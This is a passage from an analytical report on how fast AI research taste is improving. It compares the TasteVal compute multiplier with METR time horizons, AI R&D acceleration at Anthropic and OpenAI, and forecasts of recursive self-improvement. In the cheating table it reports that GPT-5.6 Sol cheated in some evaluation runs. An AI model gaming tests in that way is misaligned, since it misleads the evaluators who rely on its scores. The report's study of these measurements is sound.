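None of these tests gives a growth rate that can be compared with the 3.0-month doubling. The results on TASTE differ most from those on TasteVal. The compute multiplier on TasteVal rose more than tenfold between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.0, but both models scored close to chance on TASTE. Each TASTE score has a margin of error of ten points, so the test could have missed a modest improvement but is unlikely to have missed a large one.

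Anthropic's next-step comparison shows an improvement of 13 points. But with 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is only just distinguishable from chance.

Hall and Myers's results on research design come closest to confirming the acceleration, since models began to win in January 2026, a month after the break in TasteVal's trend. But a win rate changes fastest when the two sides are nearly equal, so steady improvement could also produce a sudden change in which side wins. Their test suggests that the recent progress in designing studies extends beyond AI research and beyond tasks with a score.

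Models look weaker on most of these tests than on TasteVal, but problem choice may not be the main reason. Hall and Myers found models weaker on questions than on designs, while Zhong and colleagues found them further behind on approaches than on problems. In most of the tests, the model has to commit itself before it sees any results. In TasteVal's hidden-score experiment, models could still learn from their results, and Opus 5.0 kept about half of its multiplier.

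In the online discussion, one of TASTE's authors similarly distinguished between taste in research where success is easy to check and in research where it isn't. The author expected models to improve quickly at the easily checked kind, because companies can train on it, but was unsure how much of this improvement would carry over to the rest.

### What would make the results comparable

A percentage of correct choices can't be converted directly into compute saved. Suppose exactly one proposal in each TASTE pair would succeed, and a laboratory runs the one it prefers first and the other only if that fails. If it chooses correctly with probability *p*, it runs 2 − *p* proposals on average. The researchers, at 77%, would run 1.23 and Fable 5, at 60%, would run 1.40. Fable 5's compute multiplier relative to the researchers is therefore 1.23/1.40, or 0.88. A perfect judge would run one proposal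 per pair, so its multiplier would be only 1.23.

The same skill could save far more computing with a longer list. If only one of 100 proposals would succeed, picking at random would take about 50 attempts on average, while a perfect judge would need one. To estimate how much computing good judgment saves, a test therefore has to specify how many options there are, how often they succeed and how much computing each one takes.

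The test would also need to include the models in TasteVal's trend, even the older ones, and human experts working under the same conditions. Kanke suggests giving an agent a fixed research budget to divide among its own experiments, letting it revise its plans after the first results, and giving human researchers the same budget. If both kept working until they reached the same standard, the ratio of the compute they used would be a compute multiplier that partly reflected their choice of problems.

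Setting that standard would be the hard part. TasteVal can compare two Researchers by score because both work on the same problem. If they chose different problems, someone would have to judge how much each result is worth, and experts often judge this inconsistently.

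## Comparison with task-length and general capability trends

No other test of research judgment has produced a growth rate to compare with TasteVal's doubling time of 3.0 months. METR's time horizon does have a measured growth rate, and its latest doubling time is only slightly longer. This similarity does not mean that the two are growing at the same speed, because they are measured in different units and their doubling times were far apart until the end of 2025.

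### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR first times professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average and are paid to do each task as fast as they can, according to its paper *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so a task that took one person two hours and another eight counts as a four-hour task. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

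Each model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the passes and failures, which in a simple form is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here *p*(*t*) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people time *t*, *h* is its time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance is 50%. With a horizon of two hours and β at 1, a model would complete 88% of half-hour tasks and 12% of eight-hour tasks.

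The last step, as on TasteVal, is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the models' results against their release dates. METR also tried linear and hyperbolic growth on models from 2019 to March 2025, but exponential growth fitted much better.

In January, Thomas Kwa explained for METR (2026) that a model's time horizon is the amount of serial human labour it can replace with a 50% success rate. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could work on them at the same time.

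A model's chance of success also varies among tasks at its horizon. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The curve assumes that every doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and recomputed the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks. Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

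### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025, METR found that AI time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that they may have doubled every four months in 2024. The tasks used to calculate these figures took people between one second and 16 hours.

In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. The change shortened the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 by about a fifth, from 165 days (5.4 months) to 131 days (4.3 months). METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the corrected figure as 129 days (4.2 months), with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days (3.4 to 5.2 months).

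METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. It includes tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the main results: GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

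A doubling time of 3.6 months means roughly tenfold growth in a year. But it falls inside the interval of the earlier fit, so it isn't good evidence that horizons have begun to grow faster. Kwa's January article also suggests that this pace isn't new. He wrote that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the original paper, or one doubling every 3.5 months, and nearly all of that growth came before the break in TasteVal's trend.

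### Why the longest tasks are hard to measure

The horizons of the newest models are much less certain than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, writes that the interval is wide because the test had far fewer very long tasks than short ones, METR more often had to guess how long people would take on the long ones, and the best models were close to completing every task. If a model passes nearly every task, the length at which it would fail half the time lies beyond most of the data.

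METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that set of tasks. The longer tasks in the November update should help, but someone still has to measure how long each one takes a person. Timing several people on a week-long task is slow and expensive, and some of them will fail the task.

Cheating makes the problem worse. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated.

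| Treatment of cheating runs | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

The first and last figures come from eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) and the middle one from R&D World. METR didn't consider any of them a robust measurement. The interval is very wide because leaving the runs out removed most of the evidence on several of the longest tasks.

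This uncertainty makes a check based on two models almost useless. Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours in February, and GPT-6 Astra had one of a working week, taken here as 40 hours, in September. These figures imply a doubling about every four months. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5.3 hours, the doubling time is 2.4 months, and if it was 66 hours, there was no growth. The two horizons also come from different sets of tasks.

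METR's doubling time is more robust than its time horizon estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. As on TasteVal, errors that all the models share largely cancel out of the slope.

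An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people. If METR had, those tasks would look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional, the newest models' horizons would be underestimated, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one.

### Two doublings in different units

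| | TasteVal's compute multiplier | METR's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Ratio of H100 hours | Hours of skilled human work |
| Human anchor | Best expert attempt on each task | Completion times for tasks of every length |
| Tasks | 8 open-ended problems in AI development | 228 in Fithian's reanalysis, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity |
| Result of one attempt | A score with no practical ceiling | Pass or fail |
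| Models | 17 in the trend, from two companies | 26 in Fithian's reanalysis |
| Period | June 2023 to September 2026 | 2019 to late 2026 |
| Doubling time from 2023 to the end of 2025 | 14.0 months | About 4.3 months |
| Latest doubling time | 3.0 months | About 3.6 months |
| Break in the trend | At GPT-5.2 in December 2025 | Faster since 2023, with no clear change in December 2025 |

If the compute multiplier *M* and the time horizon *H* both tracked the same underlying progress, there should be a stable way to convert one into the other. A simple candidate is that *M* is proportional to *H* raised to some power *k*. Then

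$$k = \frac{\text{doubling time of } H}{\text{doubling time of } M}$$

From 2023 to the end of 2025, *k* was about 4.3/14.0, or 0.31, so the compute multiplier rose by only 24% each time the time horizon doubled. The latest figures put *k* at 3.6/3.0, or 1.2, about four times as high. The multiplier now grows by a factor of 2.3 with each doubling of the horizon.

This calculation is rough, and the change in *k* is less certain than it looks. If the early TasteVal doubling time were at the short end of its interval and the recent one at the long end, *k* would be almost constant, going from 0.65 to 0.72. But both doubling times would have to be near those ends at once.

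Time horizons and compute multipliers can be expected to double at different rates. A model's horizon doubles when it moves from four-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks, however many experiments it runs. If it needs half as many experiments to reach the same result, its compute multiplier doubles, but it might pass exactly the same METR tasks as before. METR's tasks also reward good programming, while TasteVal gives every Researcher the same Coder. Between 2023 and 2025, horizons rose quickly and compute multipliers rose slowly, as would be expected if models improved mainly as programmers.

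Each scale also has ranges where a small improvement looks large. Fithian found one on METR's scale between two and 30 minutes, which the best models passed well before GPT-5.2. TasteVal may have one near the experts' level, where the experts' own curves flatten. Progress can therefore appear to speed up on one scale but not the other, even when models are improving at a constant rate.

Neither doubling time measures how much faster a laboratory makes progress. METR tried to estimate that directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

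METR's November update also tested models on work that depends on judgment, and they did much worse. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. TasteVal falls between this work and METR's older tasks because it tests judgment about experiments, but normally with a score to follow. The fast growth on both measures therefore comes from work where success is easy to check.

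### Comparing people and models by what they spend

METR has another measure that is closer to TasteVal in what it asks of a model. In July, METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon for problems where the aim is to improve a number as far as possible. It compares people and AI agents by the money they spend, including the cost of experiments, and finds the budget at which both make the same progress. In symbols,

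$$\text{expenditure horizon} = \sup\{x \ge 0 : s_A(x) \ge s_H(x)\}$$

where *s* with the subscript *A* is the agent's score after spending *x* dollars, *s* with the subscript *H* is the human's, and "sup" picks out the largest such budget. The idea rests on a pattern in earlier tests: agents make quick progress for a little money and then stall, while people start slowly and keep going. Below the horizon the agent is the better buy, and above it the person is.

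METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, and METR estimated the cost at very roughly $2,500. It then had AI agents start from the March 2026 record, a training time of about 86 seconds.

The final programs from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were no faster than the starting program, because their apparent gains were only noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, and at the human rate $3,000 corresponds to an improvement of a little over 1%.

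An expenditure horizon depends much more on how far the agent gets before it stalls than on how much it spends getting there. Suppose an agent improves the program by 2% for $500 and then finds nothing more. A person who spends $2,500 for each 1% catches up at $5,000, which is the horizon. If a better agent makes the same 2% improvement for $250, the horizon is still $5,000, whereas a measure like the compute multiplier would have doubled.

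Jaffe and Sherburn plotted scores against total spending on four of the eight TasteVal tasks, with experts' time priced at $119 an hour. Opus 5.5 consistently did better than the best human for less money. The two curves never crossed, so Jaffe and Sherburn call the model's expenditure horizon undefined.

Jaffe and Sherburn limit this finding to the budgets they observed. They see no clear evidence that the curves would cross if the experts had more than 40 H100 hours, but this remains possible. The finding also covers only half the tasks. Four small problems on one chip fall far short of the standard METR described in July, when it wrote that agents beating people at every budget across all of frontier AI research would count as automated AI research by many definitions.

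The NanoGPT results show how much the choice of problem matters. Opus 4.8 nearly matched the best experts on TasteVal, with a compute multiplier of 0.84, but it could improve the NanoGPT record by only about 1%. By then, contributors had broken that record dozens of times and used up the easy improvements. TasteVal's problems were new to everyone, so a Researcher could make large gains by combining known methods. A frontier laboratory has both kinds of problem, but experts have spent years improving its main training methods, so those are probably more like NanoGPT.

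In a survey of possible measures, also from July, METR (2026) considered what to use once agents beat people at every budget. One measure that still works is the cost of reaching a fixed score:

$$\text{relative cost} = \frac{\text{what a human spends to reach the score}}{\text{what the agent spends to reach it}}$$

Relative cost is the compute multiplier measured in money instead of H100 hours. An average expert run on TasteVal cost about 32 times as much as one by Opus 5.5, mostly because of the experts' salaries. If the model matched the expert's final score on a task with those costs, the relative cost would be at least 32, while Opus 5.5's compute multiplier is 2.30.

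METR adds that the ratio is the same at every score only if one curve is a stretched copy of the other, as when the agent does everything the human does in half the time. This condition also applies to TasteVal. METR cites evidence from other tests that newer models mostly don't improve in this way. Newer models reach results that older models couldn't have reached on almost any budget. For such models, the multiplier depends on the score chosen for the comparison.

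### Experimental taste per point of general capability

The trend in experimental taste by release date depends on both how fast models' general capability grows and how much taste improves with a given gain in general capability. To separate the two, Jaffe and Sherburn also plotted the compute multiplier against the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single scale of general capability.

The trend against the ECI also breaks at GPT-5.2. The compute multiplier doubled with every 15.7 ECI points before that model and has doubled with every 4.6 since (95% interval 3.1 to 8.8). The evidence for a break is weaker than against release dates, with a peak *F* of 14.5 compared with 26.5, but still strong (p = 0.003). Some weakening makes sense if general capability also grew faster, because the ECI would then account for part of the speed-up.

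The two sets of figures allow a rough split, using

$$\frac{\text{doublings}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{doublings}}{\text{ECI point}} \times \frac{\text{ECI points}}{\text{month}}$$

| | Before GPT-5.2 | Since GPT-5.2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months per doubling | 14.0 | 3.0 | 4.7 times as fast |
| ECI points per doubling | 15.7 | 4.6 | 3.4 times as much taste per point |
| ECI points per month | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 times as many points |

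Jaffe and Sherburn report the first two rows. The last row is the second divided by the first, not a direct measurement of the ECI. Multiplying the two changes gives the total speed-up (3.4 × 1.4 is about 4.7).

Most of the acceleration therefore comes from an increase in the taste gained per ECI point. The compute multiplier would now be doubling about every 10 months if only ECI growth had sped up, and about every four months if only the taste gained per point had changed.

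The larger factor, the increase in taste per point, is uncertain. With the earlier figure fixed at 15.7 points, the interval for the recent one gives a range of 1.8-fold to 5.1-fold. The true range is wider because the earlier figure is based on six models.

The increase has at least three possible explanations. Companies may have trained recent models more heavily on long technical projects, which would help more on TasteVal than on the average benchmark in the ECI. Because the experts' curves flatten, steady gains in general capability could also save more and more computing. Or the ECI may have too few hard benchmarks to separate the best models, in which case a point near the top could represent a larger improvement than a point lower down. Better training could continue to help, but an increase caused by a quirk of either scale would be weak evidence about research in a laboratory.

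Epoch AI found acceleration in AI capabilities on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. It notes that both fields are well suited to reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, because computers can easily check the answers. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much where answers are harder to check.

The machine learning benchmark WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent training hasn't focused on its format, in which models have no external tools. The benchmark also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change would not be easy to detect.

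Epoch AI's findings make a faster rise in the ECI plausible, since programming and mathematics are a large part of what general benchmarks test. They are weaker support for the 1.4-fold figure. That figure concerns a change in December 2025, while the speed-up Epoch AI describes is associated with reasoning models, which arrived more than a year earlier. The first reasoning models made little difference on TasteVal, where o1's compute multiplier was barely higher than GPT-4o's.

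## Comparison with measurements inside AI companies

If models have become much better at research, the companies that use them to build AI should be making faster progress too, and two internal records suggest that they are. Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. OpenAI's base models, judged by how well they predict text, have improved about seven times as fast since February 2026 as before. Neither record shows how much of the speedup came from better choices of experiment.

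### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said they wouldn't be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

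The public part of the estimate uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR found that AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The conclusion depends heavily on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change in pace, could also explain the results from public models alone. Anthropic's unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend, and adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

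Adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The lower estimate matches the rough 1.4-fold rise in ECI points per month implied by Jaffe and Sherburn's results. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the data, so the evidence for some acceleration is much stronger than the evidence for a doubling.

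METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the first speed-up in late 2025. TasteVal's trend also breaks in late 2025, but the similar dates are weak evidence that better taste caused Anthropic's acceleration, because whatever improved the company's training then could have produced both faster progress and models with better taste.

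METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points to a different input, the compute a company uses for experiments. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to get more compute. Tadepalli argues that allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

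The argument uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of progress *v* depends on research labour *L* and experiment compute *C*:

$$v \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

If AI triples the effective amount of labour and the company also triples its experiment compute, progress becomes three times as fast. The extra labour alone would have made it only 1.8 times as fast, so labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Any other cause of faster progress would reduce AI's share further.

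This depends on Anthropic having expanded its experiment compute roughly in step with the help it got from AI. It also depends on what "due to AI" means, since better AI was the company's reason for buying the extra compute. The distinction matters a lot for TasteVal, because more experiment compute and better experimental taste should have similar effects on progress and can't be told apart from the benchmark scores.

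### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning about the cause. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR says it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the missing material. METR adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

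According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR takes no payment for such work and is funded by donations, though AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

The exact size of the speed-up matters to Anthropic because its safety policy has a threshold at a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company crosses this threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly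 Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

A difference of 0.03 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. It says it is plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had crossed the company's early warning threshold, and agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

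### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI's internal measurements cover *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's chief scientist published them on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki wants developers to adopt a common measure of progress that could inform shared safety standards, and accepts that publishing the figures helps competitors see where OpenAI stands.

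The measure is log-perplexity, which is the same as the usual pretraining loss. If *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i$$

Lower log-perplexity is better. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the correct token a 40% chance would have a log-perplexity of 0.92, and a model that always gave it a 47% chance would have one of 0.76.

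*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the log-perplexity of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same unseen material from OpenAI's codebase. It fits a line with one bend, in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until then and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, which is 7.1 times as fast.

The old rate is an average over very uneven progress. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). That drop took about a year at most, but at the old rate it would have taken more than three and a half years. The models that followed GPT-4 must therefore have improved very slowly. The recent pace is extraordinary compared with those years, but much less so compared with the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

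An acceleration is still surprising, because under the usual scaling laws each doubling of training compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, so steady growth in compute should make the curve flatten. OpenAI must have increased its compute much faster than before, found much better methods, or done some of both. The losses alone aren't enough to tell which of these happened, or whether people or AI systems found any better methods.

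The choice of text may also matter, because AI companies have strong reasons to improve their models at coding. If earlier OpenAI models wrote some of the unseen code, that code may also be easier for later ones to predict. Log-perplexity also leaves out an important kind of progress, because it doesn't fall when a model is allowed to reason in writing.

Better pretraining could have contributed to the improvement on TasteVal, since a better base model is a better starting point for a model that plans experiments. But it can't easily explain how the fast trend began, because GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, two months before the bend in OpenAI's losses, and Anthropic's models improved on TasteVal at a similar rate.

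### How much of the work Claude leads

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

The share of projects that models can lead doubled at least 4.7 times in six months, far faster than the compute multiplier. But the share can't exceed 100%, so it can double fewer than two more times. It can also jump when ability rises steadily. If most projects need about the same level of skill, a model that passes that level can suddenly lead many of them.

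Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work, and their ratings may overstate Claude's role. The 26% share also doesn't account for how important each piece of work was. If Claude leads many routine projects while people lead the few that determine how good the next model will be, Claude's share of the progress is well below 26%.

In an earlier series that covers the turn of the year more directly, Anthropic had a Claude model judge whether Claude completed real coding sessions inside the company without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. However, the mix of tasks changes over time, and the engineer had still chosen the problem.

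OpenAI also published a report on research acceleration in September 2026. Mowshowitz considers METR's findings consistent with what both companies had said about their own progress.

### Speeding up a small model's training

Results on one of Anthropic's internal tests have grown at a rate very close to TasteVal's. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The speedup grew 17-fold in about eleven months, doubling roughly every 2.7 months.

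Most of that growth may not be part of the same acceleration. The period starts seven months before the break in TasteVal's trend, and measurements of two models can't show when in that period the growth happened. Between April 2025 and April 2026, the best compute multiplier on TasteVal rose only about sixfold, from 0.08 to 0.50.

The test also differs from TasteVal in that Claude writes the code itself, so programming skill counts as much as judgment about what to try. The result is the speed of the finished program, regardless of how much compute Claude used to produce it. This makes it closer to TasteVal's performance multiplier, which doubles only every 14.6 months.

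A program's speed can grow so quickly because separate improvements multiply. If each one makes the code 1.5 times as fast, Claude needs about three to reach a 3-fold speedup and about ten to reach a 52-fold speedup. A 17-fold increase in the final speed therefore takes less than four times as many improvements.

Anthropic warns against reading the figure as a real-world training speed-up, because it depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the same code 4 times as fast. This is a useful comparison for that amount of work, but Anthropic gives no figure for what people would achieve with more time.

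A project that Anthropic published in April is closer to TasteVal, because AI agents designed every experiment. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute.

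People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, as on TasteVal. The method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. This is a single case, but it shows that a method can score very well on a small version of a problem and still be much less useful for the company's products.

### Why overall progress has only doubled

| Measure | Start of the faster period | New rate divided by old rate |
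|---|---|---|
| TasteVal's compute multiplier | December 2025 | 4.7 |
| TasteVal's performance multiplier | December 2025, if it accelerated at all | about 2.5 |
| AECI, Anthropic's models | October 2025 | 1.9 |
| AECI, all developers' models | October 2025 | 1.4 |
| OpenAI's log-perplexity | February 2026 | 7.1 |

The last column compares each measure with its own past. The compute multiplier accelerated much more than general capability at Anthropic, but this doesn't mean that OpenAI's pretraining improved faster than Anthropic's models. The two measures can accelerate by different amounts because experimental taste is only one of the things that determine how fast a company makes progress.

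Most of the rise in the compute multiplier was also below the level of the best experts. A lab with such experts gains nothing by letting a weaker model choose its experiments, whether that model's multiplier is 0.28 or 0.84. In the fitted trend, no model was above 1 until Opus 5.0 in July 2026, nine months into the period METR assessed. The benefit could have started earlier, because Anthropic had stronger models internally before it released them, and its average researcher may be weaker than TasteVal's best experts. But for much of that period, AI probably helped more by writing code and running experiments than by choosing them.

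Greenblatt's equation gives a sense of what better choices are worth now. By TasteVal's definition, a multiplier of 2.30 has the same effect as 2.30 times the experiment compute. If Opus 5.5 replaced the best experts for every experiment, and the result on small tasks held for the whole laboratory, progress would be

$$2.30^{0.45} \approx 1.45$$

times as fast. If it chose only the experiments behind 26% of the compute, the gain would be about 14%. These figures are probably on the low side in one respect, because TasteVal measures compute in running time on one chip. If twice the running time is worth four times as many chips, the first figure rises from 1.45 to about 2.1.

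### The parts that speed up less

Work that AI doesn't speed up soon takes most of the time. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *k* times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole becomes faster by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computing, the gain from speeding up one part of a job is limited by the time the other parts take. Anthropic's engineers each merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The figure for the third quarter was more than 45 times, according to Infobae's October report on Anthropic's securities filing. Anthropic says these figures overstate the real gains in speed. If they were accurate, and writing code used to take half of an engineer's time, the engineer's work as a whole would be 1.8 times as fast with the first figure and just under twice as fast with the second, and it would be only twice as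 fast if coding were instant.

Anthropic has already run into limits of this kind. Human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much code, and employees now have far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI working alone can't yet produce major advances in the areas of model training that matter most, although researchers saw "signs of life".

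Cotra works backwards from METR's estimate to ask how much faster researchers must have become. Capability grows through better methods and through more training compute. If methods used to provide a share *σ* of the growth, and the part due to compute hasn't changed, then doubling the total requires progress in methods to speed up by a factor of

$$\frac{1+\sigma}{\sigma}$$

The speed-up in methods is 3 if methods provided half of the growth and 2.5 if they provided two thirds, which matches Cotra's range of about 2.5 to 3. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute keeps growing at its old rate, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods. To allow for uncertainty about AI's role, Cotra uses a speed-up in methods of 2 to 3, which gives a speed-up in labour of 4 to 9.

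Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra thinks the necessary figure may now be around 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. These reports are weak evidence because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview raised output about fourfold, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

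If Tadepalli is right about experiment compute, the required speed-up would be much smaller. Overall progress would double if labour and experiment compute both grew by the same extra factor of only 2.5 to 3. The two explanations therefore imply very different amounts of help from AI, and the public part of METR's report doesn't contain enough information to tell which is closer to the truth.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot that measured AI's help directly. Participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model, and METR randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast.

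This is the same kind of ratio as TasteVal's compute multiplier, but measured in hours of human work. On TasteVal, the multiplier rose about fourfold from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5.1, Fable 5's successor. The tasks and models aren't quite the same, and one pilot on one program is weak evidence. Still, one would expect a smaller gain when people remain part of the process, since they read, think and decide at the same speed whichever model they use.

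These limits may not stop progress from speeding up. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge the strength of the evidence for this finding.

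## What the trend implies in forecasting models

Once AI has taken over the coding, further coding skill adds little, but choosing better experiments still speeds up research, much as extra compute would. Forecasts that extend beyond that point therefore need an estimate of how fast research taste improves as models become more capable.

Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into two existing models, one from the AI Futures Project and one from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). They call the outputs "naive extrapolations, not forecasts".

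Both models tie taste to general capability, so Jaffe and Sherburn base both calculations on the rate since GPT-5.2, one doubling per 4.6 ECI points, rather than on the 3.0-month doubling time that Clark quoted. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a 4.6-point gain takes 3.9 months.

### A taste-only singularity

In simplified form, the AI Futures Model treats progress in AI software as

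$$g = \text{taste} \times \text{experiments} \times S^{-\beta}$$

*S* is software efficiency, the capability a laboratory gets from a given amount of training compute, and *g* is the growth rate of *S*. The exponent β sets how much harder progress becomes as the software improves.

Taste rises with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, *S*. If taste doubles *m* times for each doubling of effective compute, and the laboratory gets no more chips, then *g* is proportional to *S* raised to the power *m* − β. When *m* is larger than β, each doubling of software efficiency comes sooner than the last. The AI Futures Project calls this acceleration a taste-only singularity because better taste is enough to cause it without more hardware.

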